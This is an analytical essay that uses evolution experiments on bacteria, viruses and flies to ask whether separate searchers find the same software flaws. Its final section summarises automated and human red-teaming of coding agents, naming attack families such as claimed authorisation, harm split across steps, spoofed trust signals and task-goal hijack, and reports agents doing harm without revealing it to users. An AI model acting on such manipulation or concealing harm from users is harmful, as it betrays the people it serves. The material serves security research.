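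Finding a flaw does not remove it, either. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Many of these projects depend on volunteers, unlike Mozilla, which has paid engineers. Programmers also keep introducing new flaws as they add code. Some projects can remove flaws without finding them first, by deleting code. According to Linux Magazine, the kernel's networking developers are considering deleting old drivers to stop the large number of reports about them.

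A fairer test of Mozilla's claim would be to search Firefox 150, which includes the 271 repairs, again with both a stronger model and a tool that works differently. If both found almost nothing, that would be good reason to think few discoverable flaws were left. More scans with Mythos would mainly show how close Mythos is to the limit of what it can find.

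## How repeatable is evolution under the same pressure?

We could measure how predictable a search is by running it many times from the same starting point and counting how often it ends in the same place. This is rarely possible with software, because later searchers can read about earlier finds and maintainers keep changing the code. Biologists can come much closer with bacteria. When a cell divides, random copying errors called mutations may change its DNA. If a flask is too hot for the bacteria in it, a mutation that helps them grow in the heat will spread, because its carriers outbreed the rest. This search is unplanned, and mutations can't pass between separate flasks. Biologists can then read the DNA from every flask and compare the mutations that spread.

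These experiments address a small part of a much larger question, which is whether the history of life would repeat itself. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) recounts how the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the "tape of life" by some 600 million years and letting it run again. Gould thought the replay would be totally different, because accidents such as mass extinctions had decided which kinds of animal survived. But some traits have evolved many times. At least 49 separate animal lineages evolved organs that detect light. These organs fall into six types, each of which arose at least five times.

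Such lists are hard to interpret because biologists collect cases in which lineages became alike and seldom count those in which they could have but didn't. Evidence about genes has a similar problem. In a catalogue of 1,008 cases in which researchers had linked a gene to an evolved difference, 111 genes accounted for 611 cases. Orgogozo warns that researchers tend to check the already known genes first, and that the catalogue omits checks that found nothing. Bug hunters introduce the same bias when they look where others have recently reported flaws.

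Biologists often distinguish parallel from convergent evolution. *Experimental Evolution in Plant-Microbe Systems* defines parallel evolution as close relatives independently evolving similar traits through changes in corresponding genes, and convergent evolution as distant lineages evolving similar traits through different genes. For example, dolphins and the extinct reptile *Ichthyosaurus* converged on a streamlined body. Two copies of one AI model finding the same flaw is more like parallel evolution, while a fuzzer and a human auditor both finding it is more like convergent evolution.

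### 115 populations at 42.2°C

In *The Molecular Diversity of Adaptive Convergence*, Tenaillon, Rodríguez-Verdugo and colleagues (2012) grew 115 populations of *E. coli* at 42.2°C for 2,000 generations. All of them came from one ancestral strain that had adapted to the same medium at 37°C. The pressure to adapt was strong because 42.2°C was the highest temperature at which the bacteria could persist in that medium. The researchers then sequenced the full genome of one clone from each population. They excluded one population because a broken repair gene had raised its mutation rate. The other 114, which they call lines, had 1,258 mutations in total, or about 11 each.

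Every line had adapted. In competition with the ancestor at 42.2°C, their average fitness, a measure of reproductive success, was 1.42 times the ancestor's. How similar their solutions were depends on what one counts as the same:

| What counts as the same | Average share that two lines had in common |
|---|---|
| The exact mutation | 2.6% |
| The gene | 20.2% |
| The operon (neighbouring genes that the cell switches on together) | 24.5% |
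| The functional unit (genes that work together, such as the parts of one protein complex) | 31.5% |

The gene *ybaL*, which was mutated in 65 of the lines, shows how this happens. Some of these mutations changed a single letter of the DNA, others inserted or deleted a few letters, and three removed a large piece. Tenaillon and colleagues think that disabling the gene was probably useful in the heat, and many different mutations can disable a gene. The 65 lines therefore rarely share the exact mutation, even though all of them have one in the same gene.

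The researchers defined the functional units after seeing which genes mutated often. This may have raised the last figure somewhat, but most of the increase comes in the step from mutations to genes, so the general pattern doesn't depend on that figure.

They also checked how many new things each extra line revealed. By the end, further lines were adding few new genes or functional units but still many new mutations, so the list of affected genes was nearly complete while the list of useful mutations was very incomplete. From the number of repeats among the more frequently hit genes, the researchers estimated that at least 850 sites in those genes could carry a useful mutation, assuming that all sites are equally likely to mutate and equally useful. Without that assumption, the estimate could rise to several thousand. Overlap between bug hunters similarly gives too low a total when some flaws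 are easier to find than others.

Even at a coarse level, the lines did not all evolve in the same way. Each had a mutation either in a pair of genes for RNA polymerase, the machinery that copies genes into working instructions, or in *rho*, a gene that helps stop the copying, and few had both. The two kinds of mutation led to equal average fitness, so measuring fitness alone would not have distinguished them.

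### Lenski's twelve populations

The best-known experiment of this kind has fewer populations but has run much longer. *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015) describes how Richard Lenski set up 12 populations of *E. coli* in February 1988, all with the same genes and a limited supply of the sugar glucose for food. Every day, laboratory members moved 1 per cent of each culture into fresh medium. Every 75 days, or 500 generations, they froze the remainder as a record.

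The LTEE's *Repeatability of Evolution* explains why the populations count as independent. In nature, two populations may become alike because both inherited the same useful variant. Lenski started each population from a single cell, so any useful mutation that two of them share must have arisen separately in each.

All 12 populations evolved larger cells, although Lenski had expected smaller ones. Three genes acquired mutations in all 12, but the exact mutations almost always differed. To avoid picking only striking cases, *Tests of parallel molecular evolution in a long-term experiment with Escherichia coli* examined four stretches of DNA chosen because one population had mutated there. Whether those mutations had any effect was unknown when the stretches were chosen. Two of the genes, *pykF* and *nadR*, had mutations in all 11 other populations as well. The study also sequenced 36 randomly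 chosen genes for comparison and found no mutations in them, except in four populations with defective DNA repair.

The populations are also alike in how much they use each gene. The laboratory compared two of them after 20,000 generations and found that they resembled each other more than either resembled the ancestor. The researchers traced many of the changes in one population to a mutation in the gene *spoT*. The other population had no *spoT* mutation, so some other mutation must have had a similar effect. A later study of all 12 populations, *The landscape of transcriptional and translational changes over 22 years*, also found few shared mutations but very similar gene use.

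But the agreement was partly limited to the conditions of the experiment. After 2,000 generations, the populations seemed nearly interchangeable when tested on glucose, yet their performance varied at least ten times as much on maltose, even though maltose consists of two linked glucose units. Some populations later lost the ability to grow on maltose at all.

The medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. By 31,500 generations, only one population had evolved the ability to use it, although each had tested billions of mutations by then, according to an abstract quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008). The other 11 still could not use citrate after almost 60,000 generations. If Lenski had started with only those 11, their matching results would have suggested that *E. coli* could not evolve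 this ability in such a medium.

### Viruses and flies

Viruses that infect bacteria have far fewer genes than *E. coli*, and separate populations of them more often acquire identical mutations. In an early experiment, two populations of a virus with 11 genes adapted to high temperature. One acquired 14 mutations and the other 15, and seven of these occurred in both.

Miller, Nagel and colleagues (2016), who cite that result in *Love the one you're with*, ran a larger test with a related virus. They started from nine variants, each with a different mutation, and grew eight populations of each in small wells for 100 rounds of infection. They then read the DNA of several viruses from each well and had enough data to compare 68 wells.

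On average, two wells shared 27 per cent of their mutations. The share rose to 38 per cent when Miller and colleagues also counted different mutations that affected the same unit of a protein or the same regulatory feature. At least 64 of the 68 wells had a mutation that appears to delay lysis, when the virus bursts its host cell. The researchers tested this effect directly for four of the mutations and inferred it for the others.

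The experiment also shows that the pressure is easy to misjudge. The nine starting mutations had all been beneficial when the virus grew in flasks, but in 15 wells at least some of the viruses had lost theirs. The researchers worked out that uninfected cells had become scarce in the wells. A virus that burst its host early would find few new cells to infect, so it did better by staying inside longer and making more copies.

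Bacteria in these experiments depend on new mutations to adapt, while a wild fly population already contains many variants (alleles) of each gene. Barghi, Tobler and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic redundancy fuels polygenic adaptation in Drosophila*, kept ten populations of fruit flies from Florida in a hot environment. The flies in all ten came to lay more eggs. The females also had less body fat and a higher metabolic rate, and neither trait differed significantly between populations.

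The genetic changes were much less uniform. The researchers identified 99 alleles that selection had favoured over 60 generations. Most became clearly more common in only four to six of the ten populations, and only one became more common in all ten. Evidently, many different combinations of alleles could produce the same traits.

Schlötterer (2023) concludes in *How predictable is adaptation from standing genetic variation?* that repeatability at the genetic level depends much more on the founding population than on the pressure. The paper describes a second experiment in the same laboratory, with the same hot environment but flies from Portugal. This time the genetic changes were highly parallel, as they were when the researchers put Portuguese flies in a cold environment. Burny, Nolte and colleagues (2021) deliberately started ten populations from just two inbred strains in *Highly Parallel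 Genomic Selection Response in Replicated Drosophila melanogaster Populations*, and the populations changed in very similar ways.

Rêgo, Baur and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability of evolution and genomic predictions of temperature adaptation in seed beetles*, tested whether such patterns allow predictions. They kept beetles from California, Brazil and Yemen at either 23°C or 35°C. Traits evolved more repeatably at 35°C than at 23°C, but the genes involved differed more between beetles of different origin. DNA changes could predict how well beetles had adapted to heat only when the predictions were based on beetles of the same origin.

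### Overlap compared with chance

Comparing these experiments requires care because researchers measure overlap in different ways. Miller and colleagues calculate the share of each population's mutations that the other also has, then average the two shares. For the early virus experiment, the shares are 7/14 and 7/15, which average 48 per cent. Barghi and colleagues use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists. For the same two viruses, that gives 7 / (14 + 15 − 7), or 32 per cent.

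Either number is hard to interpret without an estimate of the overlap expected by chance. *E. coli* has more than 4,000 genes. If two lines each had mutations in ten genes picked at random from 4,000, they would share 0.25 per cent of their mutated genes on average. Tenaillon's lines shared about 80 times as much. The calculation is rough because long genes collect more mutations than short ones, but gene length could not explain a gap this large.

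Broader categories produce more overlap by chance. If we sorted the 4,000 genes into ten equal categories, ten random mutations would affect 6.5 categories on average, and two lines would share 65 per cent of their categories without selection. That is about twice the 31.5 per cent that Tenaillon and colleagues found for functional units. Their result is still far above chance because their units are small. The RNA polymerase unit, for example, has only six genes, and ten random mutations would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of hitting at least one of them.

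The exact repeats are the most striking when measured against chance. The *E. coli* genome has about 4.6 million letters, so a line with ten random mutations has roughly a 1 in 460,000 chance of hitting a particular letter. The observed overlap of 2.6 per cent is more than 10,000 times that. Some of the overlap comes from large deletions, which tend to recur at the same places, but single-letter changes recurred too. Seventeen lines had a mutation in the same three-letter unit of *rho*. By contrast, none of the 36 mutations that left the protein unchanged occurred in more than one line.

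The right baseline also depends on which items could have been on the lists. In Barghi's experiment, each fly population had on average 53 of the 99 favoured alleles. If each had drawn its 53 at random from the 99, the average Jaccard index would have been about 0.37. Rêgo and colleagues found a lower average index, 0.33, for genes in beetles that had adapted to cold, but this was strong evidence of repetition because the cold lines shared 296 affected genes, compared with about two expected by chance.

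The real fly populations were more alike than random draws from the 99 would be, but less alike than they would have been if each allele had been useful regardless of the others. In simulations of that case, most alleles spread in seven to nine of the ten populations.

A different baseline assumes that populations are independent but that some genes are likelier targets than others. Shoemaker and Lennon (2022), in *Predicting Parallelism and Quantifying Divergence in Microbial Evolution Experiments*, tested it on Tenaillon's data. If a gene receives a share *p* of all mutations, and a line has *n* mutations, then:

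chance that the line has a mutation in the gene = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The gene *ybaL* received 65 of the 1,258 mutations, so *p* is about 5.2 per cent. The formula gives a line with 11 mutations a 44 per cent chance of having one in *ybaL*, or about 50 of the 114 lines. The actual number was 65. The formula's estimate is too low because it allows for a line to have two mutations in *ybaL*, which no line did.

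Across all genes, Shoemaker and Lennon's predictions for mutations that change a protein were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. That average is small partly because most genes had mutations in few lines or none. Still, differences in the odds from gene to gene seem to explain much of the agreement between the lines. The formula takes *p* from the experiment, so it can't be used to identify in advance which genes will have mutations in many lines.

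### From bacteria to attackers

The level of description also affects how much attackers appear to agree, because the effect comes from how people count and would arise in any search. A figure for attackers' agreement is therefore useful only alongside the categories used and the agreement expected by chance. For example, Mao and colleagues sorted the weaknesses of AI agents into eight families. If the families were equally common and two attackers each found ten weaknesses at random, about 74 per cent of the families one attacker found would also be found by the other.

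The biological percentages don't apply to attackers, who search differently. Natural selection can favour only what helps now. As Lobkovsky and Koonin (2012) point out in *Replaying the Tape of Life*, the population that evolved to use citrate first needed other mutations that gave no advantage of their own. It therefore depended on luck to keep them. An attacker can plan a series of steps that achieve nothing separately, as the team that broke into Chroma did by combining two bugs. Attackers may therefore regularly find some solutions that evolution would find once in twelve tries.

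Attackers also copy one another, which can look like independent discovery. Miller and colleagues excluded one well because viruses from another well seemed to have got into it, which could have been mistaken for repeated evolution. They could tell from other mutations that pointed to the viruses' origin, but a bug report usually has no comparable evidence of where an attack came from.

Finally, the heat in Tenaillon's flasks stayed the same however well the bacteria adapted, whereas defenders respond to attacks. Lobkovsky and Koonin cite evidence that populations take more varied routes when their environment fluctuates. Bacteria that live alongside viruses are a closer comparison, because the viruses can evolve in response to the bacteria. According to McDonald (2019) in *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, the DNA of these bacteria changes faster than that of bacteria living alone, and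 faster still with more kinds of virus. In software, quick fixes likewise make exact repeats of an attack rarer, even if attackers keep returning to the same class of weakness.

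## Does repeated evolution mean that few solutions exist?

Two of Tenaillon's heat-adapted *E. coli* lines shared about 80 times as many mutated genes as chance would produce. Krug (2015), in *How predictable is evolution?*, compares separate populations to dice, which can match often either because they have few faces or because they are loaded. The shared mutations could therefore mean that *E. coli* has few ways of coping with heat, or that it has many but is more likely to evolve some than others.

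Populations can evolve the same changes for at least four reasons, three of which appear in Horton, Flanagan and colleagues (2021), *A mutational hotspot that determines highly repeatable evolution can be built*. First, there may be few useful mutations. Second, there may be many, but a few may help so much more than the rest that their carriers take over. Third, some mutations may arise more often than others that are just as useful, which biologists call mutation bias. Fourth, populations with a recent common ancestor start with nearly the same genes, so the same changes are open to all of them. In software, the counterparts are a short list of flaws, a few flaws that attackers value far more than others, search methods that find some flaws more often than equally useful ones, and attackers that share a model or a literature. Only the first would mean that the searchers had found most of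 the flaws.

### Orr's formula

Orr (2005), in *The Probability of Parallel Evolution*, calculated how often two populations in identical environments should end up with the same useful mutation. If *n* different mutations would each help, the average chance that both populations fix the same one, meaning that it spreads to every member, is:

*P* = 2 / (*n* + 1)

With nine useful mutations, the two populations match 20 per cent of the time. If all nine were equally likely to spread, the populations would match 1/9 of the time, or about 11 per cent.

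The difference arises because more helpful mutations are more likely to spread. Most new mutations die out by chance while few individuals carry them, and a helpful mutation's chance of surviving this stage is proportional to the advantage it gives. The model assumes that helpful mutations all arise equally often, and seldom enough to spread one at a time. It also assumes that the population is already well adapted, so that helpful mutations are rare extremes among all possible ones. In many cases, extreme value theory, the mathematics of such extremes, then implies that larger advantages are exponentially rarer.

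The formula can be derived by cutting a line at eight random points to make nine pieces, one for each mutation. Under Orr's assumptions, the lengths of the pieces vary in the same way as the mutations' chances of spreading. Two more random points, one for each population, determine which mutation each population fixes. The populations fix the same mutation if their points fall in the same piece, which means the two points are neighbours among the ten. Ten points form 45 pairs, nine of which are neighbours, so the chance is 9/45, or 20 per cent.

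Turned round, the formula seems to show how many useful mutations exist:

*n* = 2 / *P* − 1

A researcher who saw populations match 20 per cent of the time would infer that there were nine useful mutations. This estimate can be far too low if some mutations help much more than Orr's model allows. Krug discusses a gene that protects *E. coli* against penicillin. Of its 2,583 possible single-letter changes, 48 increase resistance to another antibiotic, cefotaxime. By Orr's formula, two populations should fix the same one of these 48 first about 4 per cent of the time. In an experiment with 12 lines, 10 first fixed the change with the largest effect. Two of the 12 lines picked at random would match at least 68 per cent of the time, which would imply about two useful mutations instead of 48. Krug shows that when advantages are uneven enough, the chance of a match hardly depends on *n*.

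Unequal mutation rates cause the same problem. Suppose 1,000 mutations are equally useful, but one arises as often as the other 999 combined. Two populations will both fix that one 25 per cent of the time, and matches on the others add almost nothing, so the formula gives *n* = 7.

The same experiment can produce both heavy repetition and many different solutions. In the virus wells that Miller and colleagues studied, one mutation appeared in 53 of 68 wells, but 76 of the 112 different mutations appeared in only one well each.

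### Mutations that arise more often

Horton and colleagues found a strong case of mutation bias in the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. They used a strain that could not swim because it lacked the master switch for flagella, the whip-like tails that bacteria swim with. They grew 24 populations on soft agar, where bacteria that could swim would reach fresh food. All 24 regained the ability, each through a single mutation in the gene *ntrB*, and in 23 of them it was the same change to the same DNA letter.

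That mutation was not the best available. When the researchers tested it against two other mutations in the same gene, it led at the edge of the colony in 4 of 15 trials, while the others led in 8 and 3. They then changed six nearby DNA letters without altering the protein, and the mutation's share fell from over 95 per cent to zero. Putting the matching six letters into a related strain, in which this mutation had never evolved, raised its share from zero to 80 per cent. The six letters evidently affected how often the mutation arose.

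Mutation bias also affects evolution outside the laboratory. Each letter of DNA can change into three others, and the change to the chemically most similar one, called a transition, tends to arise more often than either of the other two. Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2017), in *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation*, collected protein changes that had evolved repeatedly and appeared to be useful. If mutation rates made no difference, about a third should have been transitions. Transitions made up 43 of 63 changes in laboratory experiments and 28 of 55 in nature. They are hardly more beneficial than other changes on average, so they were probably overrepresented because they arise more often.

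Stoltzfus and McCandlish call the mechanism "first come, first served". When useful mutations are rare, the first one to become fairly common usually takes over, even if a better one was possible. When they are plentiful, several compete and the fittest usually wins, even if it rarely arises. Repetition in a very large population is therefore better evidence that a solution is good than repetition in a small one. The coding agents that attacked Android apps were closer to the case where useful mutations are rare, since each could submit only one exploit.

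### Thirteen hidden pathways

The most direct way to learn whether other solutions exist is to remove the usual ones. Lind, Farr and Rainey did this with *P. fluorescens* in *Experimental evolution reveals hidden diversity in evolutionary pathways* (2015). Their experiment is the closest biological equivalent to repairing the flaws that everyone finds.

In an unstirred tube of broth, the bacteria soon use up the oxygen except near the surface. Mutants that make too much cellulose, which acts as glue, can form a mat at the surface and thrive. Their colonies look wrinkled on a plate, so researchers call them wrinkly spreaders. Their mutations switch on an enzyme that makes a chemical signal, which increases cellulose production. The genome appears to contain 39 genes for enzymes of this type, but an earlier study had traced 26 independent wrinkly spreaders to just three pathways, called Wsp,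 Aws and Mws.

Those 26 mutants were weak evidence that there were only three solutions. Pentz, Biswas and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Extending evolutionary forecasts across bacterial species* that about 99 per cent of wrinkly spreaders arise through the three pathways. If the remaining 1 per cent arise through other pathways, a sample of 26 has a 77 per cent chance of containing none of them.

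Lind and colleagues deleted all three pathways, which did not reduce the fitness of the original bacteria, and started 200 new tubes. The bacteria still adapted, but more slowly and less reliably. After six days, 91 of the tubes contained wrinkly spreaders, whereas every tube had contained them after three days when the pathways were intact.

The 91 mutants had used 13 new pathways, three of which needed two or more mutations.

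| How the mutation worked | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Damaged a part of the enzyme that normally holds it back | 43 |
| Strengthened a promoter, the stretch of DNA that turns a gene on | 18 |
| Fused the enzyme's gene to another gene nearby | 17 |
| Made a precise change elsewhere in the enzyme | 8 |
| Combined two or three mutations | 5 |

These pathways had been available from the start. The researchers put 13 of the single mutations into the original strain, with the three common pathways intact, and all 13 produced wrinkly spreaders.

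They then used the rebuilt mutants to check whether the new solutions were worse. All 13 spread rapidly when a few of them were mixed into a population of the original bacteria. When each competed in equal numbers against one of the fittest common wrinkly spreaders, seven did significantly worse, five did about as well and one did better. Lind and colleagues conclude that most of the new types are about as fit as the old ones. This is a little generous, since seven of the 13 lost, though to a strong competitor. Those seven included all four mutants from the most common new pathway, so competition may partly explain why that pathway is rare.

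Lind and colleagues attribute the rarity mainly to how few mutations would work in the rare pathways. Each common pathway includes a part that inhibits its enzyme, and many kinds of damage to that part leave the enzyme permanently on. Sun and Lind (2023), in *Distribution of mutation rates challenges evolutionary predictability*, estimate that at least 120 mutations in a single Wsp gene would produce a wrinkly spreader, compared with two or three in each of the six rarest genes. The most common new pathway also has an inhibiting part, but that part is only about 117 letters long, and the damage must leave the rest of the same protein working.

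Sun and Lind simulated how many mutants a researcher would have to examine to find all 16 genes on their list. The median was 468, compared with 52 if the 16 genes had been equally likely to mutate. A researcher could therefore examine a hundred mutants, keep finding the same few genes, and still have an incomplete list.

Their data also show Orr's formula failing when mutation rates differ. In an earlier experiment, researchers had isolated 41 Aws mutants without making them compete, so differences in fitness should not have affected which ones they found. Twenty had the same deletion and nine had the same single-letter change. Two mutants picked at random from the 41 have the same mutation about 28 per cent of the time, so the formula would put the number of possible mutations at about six. The sample contained 12 different mutations, and Sun and Lind estimate that the pathway has at least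 145.

Pentz and colleagues repeated the deletion in a related species, *P. syringae*, which has only two of the three common pathways. After deleting both, they obtained four wrinkly spreaders, all with mutations in the promoter of the same gene. Mutations in that promoter had already turned up in populations with the two pathways intact. Four mutants are too few to show that *P. syringae* has no other routes, but the result is much less varied than the 13 pathways in *P. fluorescens*.

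The same study shows that mutation rates aren't the only factor. None of the 69 wrinkly spreaders that evolved from the unaltered strains of *P. syringae* and its relative *P. savastanoi* had a mutation in *wspF*, although this Wsp gene, the one with the 120 estimated mutations, should be an easy target in these species too. When Pentz and colleagues disabled the gene themselves, the resulting bacteria competed poorly against other wrinkly spreaders, which probably explains why no *wspF* mutants had turned up.

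### Five mutations in 120 orders

Sometimes only a few routes are usable. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues studied the antibiotic-resistance gene from Krug's example in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* (2006). Five mutations in this gene together raise resistance to cefotaxime about 100,000-fold. A population could in principle acquire them in 120 different orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1).

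The researchers built all 32 combinations of the five mutations and measured how much resistance each gave. The mutations can occur in 120 different orders. In 102 of these, at least one step fails to increase resistance, so natural selection would not favour that step. The 18 remaining orders are not equally likely. If every helpful mutation has the same chance of spreading, half of all populations will follow one of four orders. If a mutation's chance of spreading increases with how much it helps, which is more realistic, half will follow one of two.

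Many orders fail because the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. The mutation G238S makes the protein better at destroying the drug but also less stable, while M182T makes it more stable. M182T gives no measurable benefit on its own, but it increases resistance about 23-fold when added after G238S. All 24 orders that begin with M182T therefore fail.

Eighteen is small compared with the 120 orders that would be open if every mutation helped whenever it occurred, but it is more than one would expect if the combinations had random levels of resistance. Each order passes through four intermediate combinations between the starting gene and the best one. If the starting gene had the lowest resistance, four random values would be in ascending order one time in 24, which would leave about five of the 120 orders open.

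The experiment also covers only the routes to one combination of five mutations. The researchers chose these mutations because they were known to work well together, and there may be other ways to resist the drug. Lobkovsky and Koonin warn that studying only mutations already known to be important probably makes the routes look more obstructed than they would if all possible mutations were considered.

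Roy (2009) changed some of the assumptions in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*. If a population can also lose mutations and regain them, there are about 18 billion possible orders, of which only 27 increase resistance at every step. Allowing steps that have no effect, or two mutations at once, can raise the number of open routes more than a hundredfold. But the chance that two populations take the same route changes much less, because most of the added routes are unlikely. So even where evolution is truly constrained, the amount of repetition is a poor guide to the number of routes.

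Weinreich and colleagues built and measured the alternatives, including ones that might never appear in an evolving population, so they did not have to infer that routes were closed from how rarely populations took them. Nobody can build and test every possible attack on a program, but a defender can do what Lind and colleagues did.

### What happens when the common routes close

Blocking the common routes should have different effects depending on why they were common. If no other solutions exist, populations should stop adapting. If others exist but are harder to reach, populations should adapt more slowly, and the new solutions should be about as good as the old ones. If the common solutions were much better than the others, populations should still adapt, but the new types should lose when competing against the old ones. The *P. fluorescens* experiment mostly fits the second pattern,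 with some signs of the third. Blocking routes can't show how much of the repetition came from shared ancestry, because measuring that requires starting with different ancestors.

For software, the equivalent is to repair every flaw that several searchers found and then run the same searchers again with the same budget. The defender should record how long the next success takes and how much harm the new flaws could do, because the share of successful searches can fall much less than the supply of flaws. In Lind's experiment, the deletions removed about 99 per cent of the supply of wrinkly spreaders, yet nearly half the tubes still succeeded. A tube counts as one success however many successful mutants arise in it. If these mutants arise at random, 91 successes in 200 tubes imply an average of about 0.6 mutants per tube. With a hundred times as many, the average would be about 60, and practically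 no tube would fail.

A few failed searches are not enough to show that no routes remain. If Lind and colleagues had prepared only two tubes, there would have been a 30 per cent chance that both failed and the three deleted pathways looked like the only ones.

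## Do attackers of AI agents find the same weaknesses?

To measure whether attackers of AI agents converge, researchers need several separate searches and a rule for deciding when two of them have found the same weakness. Attacks that persuade a model have no faulty line of code to compare, so researchers must match them by how they work. The experiment by Mao and colleagues comes closest to this measurement.

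### Eighteen searches

They attacked Claude Code and Codex, each with three different models: MiniMax M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They tested each of the six pairings on three sets of scenarios. In AgentHazard, the attacker is the user and sends the agent three to seven messages. In AgentDyn, the attacker can change only what the agent's tools return while it shops, manages code or handles daily chores for someone else. DTap allows both routes and uses simulated business systems, such as a hospital's patient records. They ran a separate search of up to 100 rounds in each of the 18 resulting settings.

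In each round, one AI agent wrote down why an attack should work and what would prove that explanation wrong. A second agent then wrote the attack, and a third compared the result with the prediction. The setting's final list included a mechanism only if at least three tests had confirmed it, confirmations clearly outnumbered refutations, and at least one confirmed attack had caused the intended harm.

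The 18 lists contain 117 mechanisms, which Mao and colleagues sorted into eight families. The table's last column comes from a separate test on AgentHazard, in which a model wrote 540 attacks, choosing one mechanism from the setting's list for each.

| Family | How it works | Mechanisms | Tests that refuted it | AgentHazard attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed authorisation | The attacker claims a permission that nobody checks | 29 | 20.1% | 18 |
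| Harm split across steps | Each step looks harmless, but together they do harm | 23 | 7.0% | 253 |
| Benign-purpose cover | A good purpose hides a harmful action | 19 | 8.9% | 158 |
| Routine-context pretext | The harmful action looks like ordinary work | 17 | 11.6% | 60 |
| Task-goal hijack | The harmful action seems to serve the user's task | 12 | 12.2% | none |
| Spoofed trust signal | Content carries false signs of a trusted source | 9 | 19.6% | 9 |
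| Outcome manipulation | The attacker tampers with what counts as success | 6 | 9.8% | 14 |
| Fictional reframing | A story or simulation surrounds the request | 2 | 7.7% | 28 |

The total of 117 is the sum of the 18 lists, so it counts a mechanism twice if it turned up in two settings, and the number of different mechanisms may be much smaller. The families are also loose, since descriptions from the same family scored 0.281 on average on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.218 for descriptions from different families.

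Claimed authorisation appeared in 15 of the 18 settings, more than any other family, and fictional reframing appeared in only two. But tests refuted claimed authorisation most often, and the model writing the AgentHazard attacks used it less often than fictional reframing. At least in that scenario, the number of searches that found a family poorly predicted how often an attacker would use it.

### Overlap between the searches

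Mao and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of families on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The 18 settings form 153 pairs.

| What the two settings have in common | Pairs | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario and model | 9 | 0.513 |
| Scenario and harness | 18 | 0.499 |
| Scenario only | 18 | 0.471 |
| Different scenarios | 108 | 0.284 |
| All pairs | 153 | 0.345 |

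With only eight families, chance alone produces considerable overlap. The average setting had 3.56 families, so if all eight were equally common, each would have a 44.5 per cent chance of appearing in a given setting. It would have a 19.8 per cent chance (0.445 × 0.445) of appearing in both of two settings and a 69.2 per cent chance of appearing in at least one. The expected overlap is therefore about 0.198 / 0.692, or 0.29.

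The overall average of 0.345 is only slightly higher, and the difference could arise because some families appear in more settings than others. If each family kept its number of settings but those settings were chosen at random, the expected overlap would be roughly a third. The number of settings each family appears in nearly determines the overall average, because it fixes the average number of families that two settings share. The differences between kinds of pair are more informative.

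Those differences depend almost entirely on the scenario. Two searches in the same scenario overlapped by 0.471 even when they used different models and different harnesses, and using the same model or the same harness added at most 0.04. For two lists of equal length, an overlap of 0.5 means that they share two-thirds of their families. Chance would give an overlap of 0.284, which means that they share 44 per cent.

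The scenario probably matters so much because it determines what an attacker can do. An attacker who sends several messages can easily split a harmful job into steps, whereas one who can alter only a tool's output must get the agent to act on that output. Task-goal hijack appeared in seven of the 12 AgentDyn and DTap settings but in none of the AgentHazard settings. The scenario also fixes the harmful goal, which a real attacker can choose, so some of the agreement within a scenario may come from the benchmark's design.

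The choice of attacking model seems to have made little difference, although the experiment can't isolate its effect. Claude Opus 4.8 ran the searches against Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 ran those against Codex. Pairs of searches with the same scenario and victim model had different attackers, yet they overlapped as much as pairs with the same attacker. This counts against the idea that each attacking model tends to find different families. But both attackers followed the same instructions in the same search program, so they were less independent than models from different companies might be expected to be. Mao and colleagues also ran some searches with a third attacker, Qwen 3.7 Max, but compared only its success rates.

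We also don't know how much two identical searches would overlap, because each setting had only one full search. If repeating a search gave an overlap of about 0.5, then changing the model or the harness would have made no difference. A monitoring agent also ended 14 of the searches before the 100th round. One of these stopped after 28 rounds with a single mechanism on its list. A list with one entry can't overlap by more than a sixth with a list of six, however similar the two targets are.

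Human attackers show a similar pattern. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents running 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent did the harm and, in nearly all scenarios, gave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2 per cent. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An earlier paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that more than 60,000 of 1.8 million attacks on agents running 22 models succeeded.

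Dziemian and colleagues used language models to help sort the attempts into 27 strategies. They listed the three most successful strategies for each type of agent: those that call tools, those that write code and those that operate a computer screen. Only one strategy was on more than one list. They also listed the top three for OpenAI's models, Claude models and open-weight models. One strategy, text that imitates the model's own reasoning, was on all three of these lists. As in the automated searches, which attacks worked depended more on the type of task than on the model.

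Even so, the strategy labels predict little about whether an attack will succeed. Attacks that imitated the model's reasoning had the highest success rate, 4.3 per cent, only about a percentage point above the average for all attempts. An attack's success must depend largely on details that a list of 27 strategies leaves out.

### Attacks that work on many targets

If an attack on one agent also works on another, the two agents probably share a weakness. There is better evidence that agents share weaknesses than that different attackers find the same ones.

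Mao and colleagues tested transfer by freezing each list of mechanisms and allowing one new attack per task. On AgentHazard under Claude Code, attacks succeeded 77.4 per cent of the time when based on a model's own list and 67.8 per cent of the time, or 88 per cent as often, when based on a list from one of the other two models. When lists were used with the other harness, attacks succeeded 82 to 86 per cent as often as with lists made for that harness.

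Like the overlap figures, the 88 per cent needs a baseline before it can count as strong evidence of shared weaknesses. When Mao and colleagues simply replayed the attacks published with AgentHazard, 65.2 per cent of them worked. Using a borrowed list was therefore hardly better than using none, so the high transfer rate may mainly show that these agents are easy to attack in this scenario.

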